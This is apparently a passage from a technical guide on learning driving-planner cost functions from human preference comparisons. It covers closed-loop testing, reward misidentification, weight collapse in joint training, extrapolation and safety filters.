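Good scores on single plans do not guarantee good results in closed-loop tests. *EvaDrive* (Jiao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 94.9 out of 100 on NAVSIM, where the simulator carries out one four-second plan, and a 40% success rate on Bench2Drive, where the planner controls a simulated car throughout. The two benchmarks use different scenes and scores, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the closed-loop result leaves far more room for improvement.

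The behaviour of other road users is the main weakness of many simulations. Phan-Minh and colleagues replayed recorded traffic, so a vehicle behind would hit the planner's car if the planner drove more slowly than the human driver had. They therefore describe their safety score as a lower bound. But replay can also make a planner look safer than it is. If a driver in the recording braked to let the human merge, that driver will brake for the planner's car too, even if it merges more aggressively.

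Simulation provides little information about rare events unless the team runs a very large number of scenarios. If a test has no collisions in 3,000 independent scenarios, the collision rate could still be 0.1% per scenario. Simulation also can't show how the ride feels.

### Missing features

When raters agree on pairs that the cost gets wrong, the cost is missing a feature, and collecting more answers will not supply it. The solution is to ask raters for their reasons and add the features they mention. *The Reasonable Crowd* recommends asking for a comment after every answer.

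Removing a feature and testing again shows how much the planner relies on it. When Phan-Minh and colleagues removed time to collision from their scoring model, the collision rate in closed-loop driving rose from 0.001 to 0.055. Removing the feature that links a planned trajectory to the car's recent motion hardly affected collisions but lowered the comfort score from 0.84 to 0.70, a drop that testing only for collisions would have missed.

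### Correlated features that mislead

A cost can also predict answers well for the wrong reason and then produce poor behaviour, which *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* calls reward misidentification. The distractors described earlier are one cause. The paper used three simulated robot tasks and 52,326 comparisons, with labels from a known reward.

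| Task | Correct on test pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward therefore used the signed distance to the mouth instead of the absolute distance. The signed distance keeps falling as the spoon moves past the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. This earned a higher learned reward than feeding the person.

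*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a similar mistake in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. Agents can learn to run to the right instead of getting the coin.

The same could happen in driving. Suppose the car passes obstacles on the left in every comparison, and raters prefer the wider passes. A cost that includes the car's sideways position could then favour moving left instead of keeping clear of the obstacle. It would predict raters' preferences accurately on held-out scenes of the same kind, but the planner would drift left on an empty road.

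To detect this fault, the team can compare the planner's new choice with a trajectory known to be good. In all three robot tasks, the learned reward scored the poor behaviour above the good behaviour, so the optimiser had not simply failed to find the good behaviour. The team can fix the fault by removing features that have no plausible effect on raters' choices and by collecting pairs that break the correlation, such as passes on the right. In the reaching task, performance improved almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant features the researchers removed. Across the experiments, accuracy on held-out pairs was a poor guide to performance, which in some cases got worse as accuracy rose.

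### Costs that rank obvious cases wrongly

Some errors are easy to find without raters. In the running example, suppose a trajectory drives into the obstacle, with a delay of 0.1, a harshness of 0.4 and the maximum lack of clearance, 1.0. Its cost is 2.5 with the careful weights, compared with 2.2 for stop-and-wait. With the hurried weights (2, 1, 1), the collision's cost is only 1.6 and stop-and-wait's is 4.2, so the planner would choose the collision. Even with the careful weights, waiting has a higher cost than crashing if the delay is above 2.3.

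This happens because a weighted sum of bounded features gives a collision a finite cost. If no rater compared a collision with a long wait, the data may not reveal the problem. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) address badly designed driving rewards in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* cites that paper in noting that bad reward design can be particularly serious in driving.

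The team can list pairs of trajectories with an obvious order and check them after every fit. A safe stop should rank above a collision, and a normal drive should rank above standing still on an empty road. If the cost ranks a pair wrongly, the team can add that pair to the training data with a high weight. A hard constraint is safer for collisions, because then no amount of delay can outweigh one.

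### Weights that collapse in joint training

A different fault appears when a system learns the weights while learning to drive. Jiao and colleagues trained a trajectory generator and a model that scores its trajectories on five objectives. They first learned the objectives' weights during training, then replaced them with hand-set ones.

| Weights | Avoiding collisions | Progress | Comfort | Overall NAVSIM score |
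|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned jointly | 89.3 | 76.5 | 91.7 | 87.2 |
| Conservative | 99.1 | 87.2 | 100 | 93.5 |
| Balanced | 98.9 | 91.9 | 100 | 94.2 |
| Aggressive | 98.7 | 93.3 | 100 | 94.9 |

The jointly learned weights did worse on every measure. Jiao and colleagues explain that training shifted weight from harder objectives, such as safety, to those whose loss was easiest to reduce.

Suppose, for example, that the total loss is a weighted average of a comfort loss of 0.1 and a safety loss of 0.9. With equal weights, the total is 0.5. Moving all the weight to comfort reduces it to 0.1 without any change in the driving. The sign of this fault is that the training loss falls while the weights move towards one or two objectives and the driving gets worse.

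Fitting a cost to comparisons avoids this shortcut because the raters' answers are fixed. If the cost gives safety no weight, it predicts those answers badly and the loss rises. A team that also trains the planner should therefore fit the weights first and freeze them, then collect new answers from the raters before changing the weights.

The hand-set weights are also a reason not to rely on one overall score alone. The aggressive version scored highest because it made more progress, even though it was slightly worse than the conservative one at avoiding collisions. Someone who cares more about safety might rank the conservative version higher.

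### Trajectories unlike any that raters compared

A linear cost extrapolates in a straight line beyond the data. Suppose raters compared trajectories with a harshness between 0 and 0.4, and the true cost of harshness $h$ to them is $2.5h^2$. In that range, a linear cost with a weight of 1 on harshness stays within 0.1 of the true cost. The planner then finds a fast swerve with a delay of 0.1, a harshness of 1.0 and full clearance. Its learned cost is 1.1, slightly less than the 1.2 of the slow pass A, so the car swerves, even though the true cost is 2.6 for the swerve and 1.1 for A.

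The planner can detect a trajectory unlike those the raters compared by checking whether each feature lies within the range they saw. It also needs to check for unusual combinations of features, for example by measuring the distance to the nearest trajectory in the comparison data. If a posterior over the weights is available, disagreement between its samples about the trajectory's cost is another warning. But the samples can agree and still be wrong, because they all give a cost that is linear in the features, even where the true cost is not.

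The direct remedy is to show raters the trajectories the planner now chooses, refit the cost using their judgments, and repeat. Until raters have judged such trajectories, the team can remove these from the candidate list.

### Hard constraints and safety filters

Before the planner ranks candidate trajectories, a safety filter removes any that break a hard constraint. The filter protects only against the errors in the learned cost that its checks cover.

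The filter used by Phan-Minh and colleagues checks whether the car could follow a candidate trajectory for one second and then brake safely. It assumes that vehicles ahead brake at 3.5 metres per second squared, while the car builds up gradually to 2.5. The car must never come within 1.5 metres of the vehicle ahead. If both vehicles are travelling at 10 metres per second and the candidate holds that speed for the first second, it passes the filter only if the initial gap is at least about 21 metres.

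With a gap of 30 metres, the learned score still determines whether the car moves closer or stays back. The filter's protection is limited by the assumptions it uses. If the vehicle ahead brakes at 8 metres per second squared, a gap of 21 metres is too small for the gentle braking assumed in the check, and the car has to brake harder.

Phan-Minh and colleagues compared their planner with and without the filter in 3,000 replayed scenarios.

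| | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Tailgating rate | 0.017 | 0.006 |
| Comfort score | 0.830 | 0.815 |
| Progress score | 0.986 | 0.971 |

The filter made driving safer but slightly reduced comfort and progress. On the Las Vegas Strip, the safety driver took over twice because of undesired behaviour in 8.8 miles of autonomous driving without the filter, and never for that reason in 6.9 miles with it. If the filter had made no difference, 6.9 miles without such a takeover would happen about one time in five, so the road test adds little evidence. The planner learned from demonstrations, but a team could use the same filter with a cost learned from comparisons.

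A filter needs a fallback for moments when no candidate passes, such as the emergency stop in PDM-Closed. The filter can also hide a bad cost function, because the car drives safely as long as the filter keeps removing the lowest-cost trajectory. The team should record how often it does so. If the rate rises from 1 scene in 1,000 with the old weights to 1 in 50 with the new ones, the new cost is probably worse at judging safety, even if the number of collisions has not changed.
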